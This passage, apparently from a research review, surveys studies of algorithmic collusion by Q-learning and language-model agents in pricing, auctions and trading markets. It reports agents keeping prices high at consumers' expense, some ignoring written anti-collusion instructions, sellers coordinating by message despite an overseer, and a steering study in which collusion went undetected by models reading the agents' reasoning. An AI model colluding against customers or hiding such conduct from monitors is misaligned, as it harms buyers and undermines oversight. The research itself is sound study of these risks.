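The two-price market shows how spurious collusion can arise. Suppose a program happens to try the low price only in rounds when its rival does too. It records a profit of 10 for the low price and 15 for the high one, so it settles on the high price. It never learns that it would earn 22 by charging the low price while its rival charges the high one. No threat keeps the price high, and a little more experimentation while the rival's price is high would end the arrangement.

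Abada and Lambin (2023) studied Q-learning programs that buy, store and sell in a setting modelled on energy markets. They attribute the seemingly collusive prices that resulted to imperfect exploration rather than to any sophistication in the programs.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that the learning rule can determine whether prices stay high. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the cell for the price the program actually charged. Under synchronous updating, the program also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's choice, and updates those cells too. After a round in which both sellers price high, it records 15 for the high price and 22 for the low one. In their simulations, synchronous updating brought prices down to the competitive level. The result is strongest for programs that count only the current round's profit, which could never have sustained a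 punishment strategy anyway. Synchronous updating also requires a seller to know how many customers a different price would have brought in, which real sellers can only estimate.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learning programs with enough random experimentation show no collusion, whereas in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues more experimentation tended to raise the index. The results probably differ because Calvano and colleagues let experimentation fade to nothing. Programs that experiment for a long time and then stop have time to find a stable arrangement, which continued experimentation would keep disrupting.

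In the broadest critique, Den Boer and colleagues reduced the standard experiment to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price, so that they could check every possible strategy. Only about 43% of runs ended with both programs using strategies that punish price cuts and that neither could improve on. Yet both programs charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time. Much of the overpricing therefore had some other cause.

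They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Seller B answers any cut by seller A with one round of low prices, after which both return to the high price. When A is forced to cut, it gains 0.030 in that round and loses 0.115 in the next, so the cut looks like a punished deviation. But A never responds to cuts by B, so B could undercut in every round and earn about 9% more. B charges the high price only because it has not discovered this, and a test that forces only A to cut can't reveal it.

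Their third objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With δ at 0.95, all the profit a firm earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total, but the programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle and choose almost entirely at random for the first 165. A firm that valued future profit this way would gain almost nothing from the eventual collusion. It would also do better with a different program. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a well-known learning rule that ignores rivals' past prices and gradually favours whichever of its own prices have earned most. In a test with much more patient firms, Exp3 earned more against a Q-learning rival than Q-learning did, and sharply reduced the rival's profit.

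This objection is a convincing reason to doubt that a rational firm would buy a Q-learning program, and the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning. The objection is weaker against the possibility of learned collusion in general, because firms can train programs before deploying them and other programs learn faster. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* is milder than the 2022 draft. It accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, though far too slowly to matter to the firm, and concludes that the threat from autonomous collusion "remains to be seen".

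### The defenders' replies and a new audit

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues defended their original results, again classifying them as genuine collusion because of how the programs responded to forced price cuts and because prices depended on how patient the programs were. Their 2020 paper had already reported that in about half of runs each program was playing its best response to the other, and that on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of the profit available to them. It also reported that after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, as they would in a price war, which is hard to explain as a mechanical return to normal.

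Studies of newer programs provide some evidence that algorithms can learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a more advanced algorithm that chooses from a continuous range of prices, and found that it can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, the learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from undercutting was typically only a few hundredths of a percent. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) likewise describes deep-learning programs that sustain high prices through a recognisable pattern of reward and punishment.

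In the most thorough challenge to the original result, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in almost the same market, then switched learning off to examine exactly what each pair had learned. The high prices appeared again. They calculate their index of 0.67 from prices, whereas the original 0.85 was based on profits. If both sellers charged the average price reported in the paper, the profit index would be about 0.87.

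In the forced-cut test, a single-round cut was again unprofitable, this time in 92% of pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable plan against each settled program, allowing for its reactions over many rounds. That plan raised profit by 17.5% on average. The programs deterred single-round cuts but not a much more profitable kind of undercutting, which neither program had ever tried.

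Three further tests made the response look less like punishment:

- When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival nearly always cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut. A punishment rule may react to any departure from the usual price, so this is not decisive, but a human cartel would hardly punish a member for charging more.
- When they matched programs with a rival that would cooperate until undercut and then price low for ever, 77% undercut it within four rounds and lost the cooperation permanently.
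- When they paired programs from different training runs, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The programs had learned to fit one particular partner and had no general strategy to take elsewhere.

The programs did not learn a genuine punishment strategy, although the same table of 3,375 cells can hold one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such strategies into it by hand, and both worked as intended.

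The gap between a missed profit of 0.2% and one of 17.5% remains partly unresolved. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the original measure as checking only one price change at a time, whereas Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response. Training also matters. When the new study trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, though five pairs is a very small sample. On balance, the high prices are well established for these programs, but the claim that punishment enforces them is much weaker than it appeared in 2020. Frick's results suggest that the answer may differ for other algorithms.

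### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without a threat or a mistake, contrary to what the dispute so far assumes. In their model, one seller uses a learning program with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that over time it earns at least about as much as it would have earned from the best single price chosen with hindsight. The other seller then picks a pricing policy that earns well against that program. Prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller's policy ignores what its rival does and so cannot contain a threat.

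In a simplified case, one customer arrives each round, will pay up to 10, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers. Neither seller has any costs, so competition would push the price towards zero. Suppose the first seller uses a learning program, while the second charges 4.90 in a random half of the rounds and 10 in the other half, whatever its rival does. The program can charge just under 4.90 and always make the sale, earning about 4.90 a round, or charge just under 10 and make the sale half the time, earning about 5 a round. It therefore learns to charge nearly 10. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it charges 4.90, earning 2.45 a round on average, and customers pay about 7.45 on average.

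The program has learned to keep its price high without either seller punishing the other. This is its best reply because the second seller sometimes charges high prices. The second seller has no reason to undercut in every round, because the program would adapt and lower its own price too.

Exp3, the rule that den Boer and colleagues used to beat Q-learning, is a no-regret algorithm in its standard form. A firm that switches to a better program may therefore still end up in a market with high prices. The theorem assumes that the second seller chooses its policy after the first seller's program is in place, which is plausible when one firm adopts pricing software before its competitor does.

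### Why the explanation matters for regulation

Buyers pay more under each of these explanations. In the standard experiment, the average price of about 1.78 is roughly 20% above the competitive price, whether punishment or ignorance keeps it there. The law, however, has mostly targeted a particular cause of high prices. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), US law has for over a century relied on bans on "backroom deals" to keep prices fair. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that tacit collusion has been largely legal partly because people find it hard to achieve without talking, and that AI agents may remove that difficulty while leaving no evidence of an agreement.

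The cause also determines which test would work. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulated copy of its market, which no one can do with a human manager. If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, forcing one program to cut its price is a sensible test. But it would miss the threat-free pricing in the last example, and it could mistake two badly trained programs for a cartel. To tell these cases apart, an examiner would also have to force price rises, change the programs' partners and calculate whether some plan of undercutting would earn more.

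The right remedy depends on why prices stay high. If programs punish price cuts, a regulator could limit how they react to rivals. Klein notes that collusion in the turn-taking market would disappear if sellers had to change prices simultaneously or could not take rivals' prices into account. Neither rule can be relied on in other markets, since the programs of Calvano and colleagues kept prices high while moving simultaneously, and Klein points to other work in which programs that ignored their rivals also overcharged. If poor exploration is the cause, more experimentation or a better learning rule might be enough. If two programs have adapted to each other, retraining one or bringing in a new competitor would break the arrangement, though perhaps only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs and let them go on learning, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20,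 then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

A rule that targeted high prices directly would avoid the argument about what caused them. But it would need a reliable estimate of the competitive price, which can be calculated exactly in a simulation but not in a real market.

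## Does the effect hold for language models, mixed markets and real sellers?

Language-model agents push prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, so the long training the early simulations needed is no longer a strong reason to dismiss them. Differences between sellers lower prices in some experiments and raise them in others. Data from real petrol stations and online shops fit the idea that pricing software weakens competition, but they can't show that the software learned to do so.

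### Language models skip the long training

The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Fish and colleagues put language-model agents into the same simulated market. After each round, an agent saw every seller's price and its own sales, but it did not see the demand formula and was not told that its competitor was a machine. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that these agents ran on GPT-4 for 300 rounds and reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. A shop that reprices every five minutes would complete 300 rounds in 25 hours.

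Small changes in wording affected prices. Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but the profit-focused version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could write either version without thinking about competitors, and a regulator who read them would struggle to find anything wrong with the more harmful one.

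In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the effect holds with random noise, unequal demand for the two products, and sellers that use different pricing agents. It also holds with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, so better reasoning doesn't remove it.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers looked at what the agents wrote before choosing a price. Agents with the profit-focused instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. This could be a coincidence, so the researchers rewound the simulation to a chosen round, replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage about price wars from another run, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When the inserted passage was about undercutting, it set lower prices.

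The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by charging low prices for several rounds, which resembles the punishment that economists look for. This evidence is weaker, because an agent that just moves its price towards its rival's last price would produce a similar pattern.

A firm needs a reason other than speed to buy such an agent. Den Boer and colleagues argued that a rational firm would not choose Q-learning, because other programs earn more. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested language-model agents against older learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. An agent that revised its prices every 25 rounds earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard programs. It did so by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting,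 which kept prices fairly low. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that use the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. One of these earned 71% of the combined profit against a differently configured language-model agent. Still, a firm whose competitors use slower software has a plausible reason to switch, even if it doesn't expect to collude.

### Telling agents not to collude

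An obvious safeguard is to forbid collusion in the instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tests this with two sellers, both running a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The market was the standard one, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Each agent's records initially held a price near the competitive level, and each result is the average of 20 runs of 300 rounds. The researchers then gave some of the same instructions to GPT-5.4.

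| Instruction | DeepSeek-R1: price | DeepSeek-R1: collusion index | GPT-5.4: price | GPT-5.4: collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a description of how cartels work | 2.07 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.00 |

In the DeepSeek market, customers paid more under the prohibition, and sellers earned less because they chose their prices poorly. Warnings did a little better. Telling the agents that the government was monitoring them lowered the index to 0.28, while adding another agent that could fine them lowered it only to 0.39.

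These results reflect the small model's competence as much as collusion. When the same model had a market to itself, and so nobody to collude with, it still set too high a price, charging 2.14 on average and earning only about 72% of the available profit. The starting index of 0.44 is therefore some evidence of tacit collusion, but the high prices after the prohibition look more like confusion.

GPT-5.4 followed the prohibition and priced at the competitive level. GPT-5-mini went further in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025). Two agents with a long-term profit goal charged 2.31, but when they were also instructed to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04, barely above the unit cost of 1.

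Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) that included the same model, GPT-5 Mini, and two others. Sellers chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. A written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. An instruction that works in only some markets is a poor safeguard, especially since firms have little incentive to include it.

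Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. In the DeepSeek experiments, the researchers picked out the rounds that did most to raise or lower expected profit and recorded the model's internal activity as it reasoned. They then added the difference between the two groups to the model's activity in new runs, a technique called steering. Depending on the direction, steering lowered the index to 0.01 or raised it to 0.78. Yet a language model that read the agents' reasoning put the average probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout, and a panel of seven models that scored the same reasoning did not detect the change either.

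Fish and colleagues showed that an agent's written reasoning can influence its prices, but other influences may not appear in that reasoning. Steering is an artificial intervention, so the steering result shows that agents can collude without their written reasoning revealing it, but not how often this happens. The result is one argument for certifying pricing agents by their behaviour.

### Sellers that differ

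Calvano and colleagues found that differences in cost or demand did not remove the effect, but their sellers all ran the same learning program. Real competitors may buy software from different suppliers and give it different goals and data. Keppo and colleagues, Lee, and Bichler and colleagues each tested markets of this kind.

| Study | Sellers and models | Length | What lowered prices | What left prices high | Who gained |
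|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | Two to five; DeepSeek-R1 in two sizes, and Q-learning | Up to 1,000 rounds, 10 runs each | An impatient rival, unequal data, a Q-learning rival, a fourth and fifth seller | A smaller model as rival | The better-informed seller, by undercutting |
| Lee | Four; budget models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek | 200 rounds, 20 runs each | All four models together | Gemini with Claude or with DeepSeek | DeepSeek most, then Claude, Gemini and GPT |
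| Bichler and colleagues | Two to four; mainly Gemini 3 Flash, also GPT-5.6 Terra | 300 rounds, single runs for mixed markets | Two kinds of agent among three sellers | Two kinds of agent among two sellers | Usually the seller just below the highest price |

Keppo and colleagues used the same model in most of their tests and varied the conditions. Two identical, patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. The average fell to 1.62 when one agent had instructions to consider only the current round's profit, and to 1.58 when only one agent could see its rival's past prices. In a typical run of that last test, the better-informed agent tried small price cuts and, when its rival did not react, settled at 1.55 while the rival charged 1.60.

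A Q-learning rival that had finished learning brought prices nearly to the competitive level, while one that was still learning brought them to about 8% above that level. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 made almost no difference to the final price, although the pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

Keppo and colleagues also found that additional sellers made high prices harder to sustain, but extra competitors help customers less than the reported percentages suggest. The average price was 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, which they report as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price. All three percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, which is too high a benchmark because the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers in a market with the same parameters, which makes 1.63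 23% too high, about the same overcharge as with two sellers. The demand formula gives a competitive price of roughly 1.31 for five sellers, so 1.51 is still about 15% too high. For three sellers, the formula gives a monopoly price of 2.00, the same as the average price the agents charged.

How easily high prices fall also depends on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. An impatient rival lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, and unequal data lowered it to 2.09. Prices fell in the DeepSeek tests too, but with GPT-5-mini even the lower prices were above the monopoly price of 1.93, so these differences gave customers little protection.

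Lee instead gave every seller the same instructions and data and varied the model. When all four sellers used the same model, the collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because it priced too high, not because it competed hard. Its average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers, so many customers bought nothing and profits fell.

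The average index across all the mixed markets was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for identical sellers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The index varied more with the particular combination of models. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for the two models separately. With one seller of each of the four models, the index fell to 0.02. These comparisons are only suggestive, because most are not statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of tests. The clearest exception is the four-model market.

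The opening price explains much of the pattern. Gemini started at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds, then left them almost unchanged at the level they had reached. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Prices in these markets seem to have stayed high more because the models rarely changed them than because of any threat of punishment.

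That inertia was costly for the seller that kept its price high. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage of about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit each round. GPT earned less than every partner because its prices kept drifting. Two GPT sellers kept 54 of 60 markets from settling.

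Lee used each supplier's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the ranking of models may not last. The general finding that one participant can set the price level for a whole market seems more likely to last.

Bichler and colleagues varied how a firm connects the model to its market. One kind of agent set a price every round after seeing the full record, including its rival's prices. The other revised its prices only every 25 or 50 rounds and saw a summary of its own results, without the rival's prices. Both kinds sold in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer, which should make competition fierce. But identical agents with the full record kept prices high, and customers received only 15% of the gains from trade, compared with 95% with the summary-based agents.

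The researchers then changed one feature at a time in the standard market, with five runs of each version. Having the agent give probabilities for several prices instead of naming one made no difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. All the changes together lowered it to 0.13. This supports Keppo and colleagues' finding that data about rivals helps to keep prices high.

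Hiding that data is not a dependable remedy, however. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full record with a summary-based agent that updated every round. When both could see prices, the agent with the full record stayed at the highest price allowed. The summary-based agent matched that price two-thirds of the time, priced one step lower otherwise, and earned 66% of the profit. When the summary-based agent could not see its rival's price, prices cycled at a lower average level but stayed well above the competitive range. The summary-based agent inferred from its own sales that high prices were safe, and earned 71% of the profit. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact shares mean little.

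### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they mixed sellers in different ways. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' goals and information, while Lee varied the model and kept goals and information the same. A seller that cares only about today's profit always has a reason to undercut its rivals, and one that can watch an unresponsive rival has a chance to undercut it. Lee's sellers all had long-term goals, and most stopped cutting prices after the opening rounds.

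Differences between sellers may bring prices down when they lead to continued undercutting and the high-priced seller responds. If a follower prices just below a leader that tolerates it, both can charge far more than the competitive price. This account fits the leader and follower in Bichler and colleagues' visible-price run, and DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller version in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. It would also explain why Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different suppliers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

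Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithms. Their tests with Q-learning support this, but Lee's results suggest that buying language models from different suppliers would not be enough. If a regulator looks for the seller that raised the price, that seller may turn out to have profited least.

### Petrol stations and online shops

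Simulations can include some of the unpredictability of real markets. In the DeepSeek experiments, the index was 0.46 when demand changed randomly by up to 50%, almost the same as without those changes. But a simulated market still has a fixed set of sellers with one product each and a stable demand formula, so evidence from real sellers is needed.

The best-known field study is by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), who examined German petrol stations. They did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. According to Lee's summary, where two stations competed locally, margins (the gap between price and costs) rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

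Better demand forecasting should help a station whatever its rival uses, so a gain that appears only when both stations adopt pricing software points to an interaction between the two systems. It doesn't prove that the systems learned to collude. The method may count a station as an adopter when it changed its pricing for some other reason, such as a new manager. Two adopters may also have bought software from the same supplier with the same built-in rules.

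Studies of online shops leave similar gaps. Lee's review cites Chen and colleagues (2016), who found that automated repricing was widespread on Amazon, and Musolff (2022), who found patterns there consistent with tacit collusion. It also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who showed that all sellers' prices can rise when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology. A slow seller gains little from cutting its price if a rival will match the cut within minutes, and a simple hand-written rule can do the matching. So when prices rise after sellers adopt pricing software, a learned strategy may not be the cause.

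Researchers rarely see sellers' software, its instructions or its records, and they can't tell from prices alone whether a strategy was learned or designed. They also can't calculate the collusion index for a real market, so they rely on comparisons, such as margins before and after sellers adopt the software.

More recent data cover a wider range of firms but reveal less about the cause. Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs related to AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Firms that adopted AI pricing also saw faster growth in their markups, the amounts they charge above cost. Either softer competition or more skilful pricing could explain this. Fish and colleagues also describe a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), in which managers with weaker cognitive skills set lower prices, got into more price wars and earned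 less. Software might therefore raise markups just by pricing as well as a skilled manager.

None of these field studies isolates the effect of language-model agents. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues considered such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The petrol and Amazon evidence comes mostly from older software, and the researchers could seldom inspect how it worked.

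## Do bidding and trading agents learn to coordinate or manipulate?

Bidding and trading agents do learn to coordinate or manipulate in simulations. Learning bidders come to bid low in some kinds of auction but not others. Learning traders avoid competing with each other and, in the newest experiments, inflate price bubbles together. None of the researchers has shown this in a live market.

### First-price and second-price auctions

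Websites sell advertising slots in auctions that last a fraction of a second. The highest bidder wins, and pays its own bid in a first-price auction or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Say a slot is worth €1.00 to each of two advertisers, who bid €0.60 and €0.40. The first advertiser pays €0.60 in a first-price auction and €0.40 in a second-price one.

If bids rise in five-cent steps and must stay below €1.00, the competitive result in both formats is that both advertisers bid €0.95. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tested whether two Q-learning programs would reach this result. Each program chose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95 for an item worth 1. It kept one running estimate per bid and no record of its rival's bids. The experiment consisted of 1,000 runs of a million consecutive auctions each.

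In second-price auctions, the programs ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, the seller received only 0.24 on average, about a quarter as much.

Punishment can't explain the low bids, because these bidding programs had no record of their rival's moves and so couldn't respond to any particular move. The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, needed such a record to keep prices high.

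Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what happens after one program outbids the other. When both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, each wins half the time and earns an average of 0.35 per auction. Eventually one tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65 each time. The other program, which now earns nothing, tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each then averages only 0.325, slightly less than when both bid 0.30, so the programs tend to drift back down and keep moving among low bids.

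In a second-price auction, a winning program has no reason to lower its bid to just above its rival's. If the rival bids 0.30, the program pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95.

The researchers' tests gave little support to two other explanations. One was that first-price bidders have fewer chances to find a profitable increase. When both bid 0.20, each averages a profit of 0.40, so a higher bid raises profit immediately only if it is below 0.60, whereas in a second-price auction any higher bid does. But the results barely changed when the programs could move only one step at a time. The other explanation was that second-price bidders never discover low bids. When the researchers started them at 0.40, they still climbed to 0.95 with enough experimentation.

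### Telling bidders the winning bid

A small change to the first-price auction removed most of the effect. After each auction, the seller told both bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then update its estimates for every bid at once, as in the synchronous pricing experiments of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Once both programs bid 0.35, this information shows that 0.30 would now lose, so each program lowers its estimate for that bid. With this change, bids rose to around 0.90.

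Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved display advertising in its Ad Manager service from second-price to first-price auctions. The change is consistent with the simulations but doesn't test them, because nobody outside Google can see what the bids would have been without the information.

Market design can therefore matter as much as the algorithm. The bidders' intended purpose never changed, but the seller's revenue depended on the payment rule and a piece of feedback. A classification based on purpose would put the harmless bidder and the harmful one in the same class. It would also overlook the auctioneer, who may be able to fix the problem without changing the bidders' software.

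The best design may differ for other programs, however. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders that remember recent bids could use this information to take turns winning. In theory, taking turns is easier in second-price auctions. If the designated winner bids 0.95 and the other bidder bids 0.05, the winner pays only 0.05, while the other bidder would have to pay at least 0.95 to win instead. The second-price format, which performed best in the experiment, could therefore be more vulnerable to collusion between bidders with memory.

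*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* raises the more basic objection that the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms mostly spread a fixed budget over many auctions, which is a different problem from learning the value of each bid through repeated play. The weakness of first-price auctions may therefore come from Q-learning rather than the format. This is a good reason not to apply the 0.24 figure to real advertising, and it strengthens the case for testing bidding software together with the rules of the auction it will enter.

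### Electricity markets

Electricity markets look well suited to learned coordination because the same few power companies submit offers day after day, but the evidence for it is thin and comes only from simulations. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites Tellidou and Bakirtzis (2007), who found tacit collusion in simulated electricity markets even under competitive conditions. Abada and Lambin also found high prices in their energy-storage simulations, but attributed them to poor exploration.

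High electricity prices are also hard to interpret because one company can sometimes raise them alone. Many markets accept the cheapest offers first and pay every accepted seller the price of the last offer needed. For example, suppose a company has two plants, each able to supply 50 megawatt-hours at a cost of €20 per megawatt-hour. If it offers both and the market price is €30, it makes a profit of €1,000. If it holds one back and the grid operator has to call on a plant that charges €80, the remaining plant makes a profit of €3,000.

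A learning program could discover this without cooperation from rivals. Buyers would still pay more, but a test designed to find collusion would miss it.

### Language-model agents in a double auction

In a double auction, the format stock exchanges use, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated one over 30 rounds with five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents. Each agent could trade one lot of metal per round, and a lot was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer. The sellers' basic goal was to maximise profit.

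The researchers first compared sellers that could message one another with sellers that couldn't, running ten sessions of each. They then added a warning that an overseer was reading the messages, a demand from the "CEO" for healthy profit margins, or both. The sellers in these tests ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
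| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and CEO's demand | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and CEO's demand | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher and more similar prices. The evidence that buyers paid more is weak, because the uncertainty ranges for the first two trade prices overlap. The sellers with messages also earned less in total despite a larger margin on each lot, so they must have sold fewer lots. Coordination by message is explicit, and without messages asking prices did not stay above $90 after the first ten rounds, so the experiment offers little evidence of tacit collusion.

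The CEO's demand had the clearest effect. The CEO told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades, and threatened to decommission any that failed to keep healthy margins. An agent could do well on that measure by selling rarely at a high price, even if its total profit fell. This is closer to a strategy the agents were ordered to follow than one they learned, and the overseer's warning did almost nothing to counter it.

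With five lots for sale and five buyers who each want one, supply matches demand at any price between the two valuations, $80 and $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, but a price of $96 may just mean that the sellers bargained harder than the buyers.

### Two ways for traders to end up cautious

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a financial market in which Q-learning programs play informed speculators, who know an asset's value before the rest of the market does. The market also has noise traders, who buy and sell at random; investors who respond to the price but not to news; and a market maker, who sets the price after seeing the incoming orders.

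An informed trader's own orders move the price and so erode its advantage. For example, an asset might trade at €100 but be worth €112, and each lot that speculators buy might raise the price by €1. If two speculators buy four lots each, the price rises to €108 and each earns 4 × €4 = €16. If they buy only three each, the price rises to €106 and each earns 3 × €6 = €18. But a speculator that buys four while its rival buys three earns 4 × €5 = €20. As with the petrol stations, both do better if both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more.

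Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated sessions with two speculators for each setting. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the collusion index averaged about 0.75. At that level, the speculators earned only about 10% more profit than under competition, because even a perfect cartel gains little in such a market (12.5% in the example above).

The programs couldn't see each other's orders, but they could see the previous price. They had learned to trade cautiously until the price moved suspiciously far and then trade aggressively for a while, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. The researchers tested this by adding unexpected random orders that pushed the price against the speculators. An addition equal to 0.25% of a speculator's typical order produced no reaction on average, but additions of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive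 trading in the next period, which cut both speculators' profits. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the index fell to zero.

That is stronger evidence of punishment than a forced price cut alone, but it leaves open an objection from the pricing debate. Dou and colleagues found that no small change of strategy would have increased a program's profit, though they accept that the programs fall short of a full equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found highly profitable plans in the pricing market only when they searched over many rounds.

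When random trading was heavy, the programs still earned more than under competition, but this time because they became too cautious. Suppose a program places a large order and random buying pushes the price against it. The program records a heavy loss and stops placing large orders, so it never gets the later results that would correct its low estimate of their profit. After a lucky result, it keeps placing large orders and its estimate returns to normal. Large orders suffer the worst losses, so over time the programs abandon them.

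Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In the second, when they forced one speculator to trade more aggressively, it made more money and its rival did not retaliate, but it still went back to its cautious orders in the next period. This resembles the "spurious" collusion in the pricing experiments.

More random trading weakens the threat of punishment, because prices reveal less about what rivals did, but it strengthens the learning bias. The index was therefore high when random trading was very light or very heavy, and lower in between. Programs that gave more weight to recent results were more prone to the bias. Both routes make prices less informative and make it harder for others to trade without moving the price.

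Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion by definition requires a secret agreement. This is a reasonable point about language, especially for the second route, which amounts to a shared mistake. But other investors trade on worse terms whatever the behaviour is called.

A better reason to doubt how far the results apply is that the programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second, that is between 230 days and nearly 1,600 years of non-stop trading, although high-frequency traders act much faster. Another is that all the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps both routes but isn't strictly necessary, and that real trading firms often build on similar models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that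 markets can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but agents running the same underlying model may all make the same error.

### Traders that plan ahead

In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* publicised a second paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, about traders that manipulate the price. These traders target positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

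In a made-up example, good news raises an asset's value from €100 to €110, and two informed traders buy until the price reaches €115. Trend-followers see the rise and push the price to €125. The informed traders then sell their holdings to the trend-followers above €110, and the price falls back. The scheme also works in reverse after bad news.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why a bubble is harder to coordinate than ordinary restraint. Once the bubble is large, each trader has an incentive to sell before the other, so a plan that suited both at the start may no longer suit either. Punishment is also weak, because if no large bubble forms, there is little profit to take away from a trader that broke the plan.

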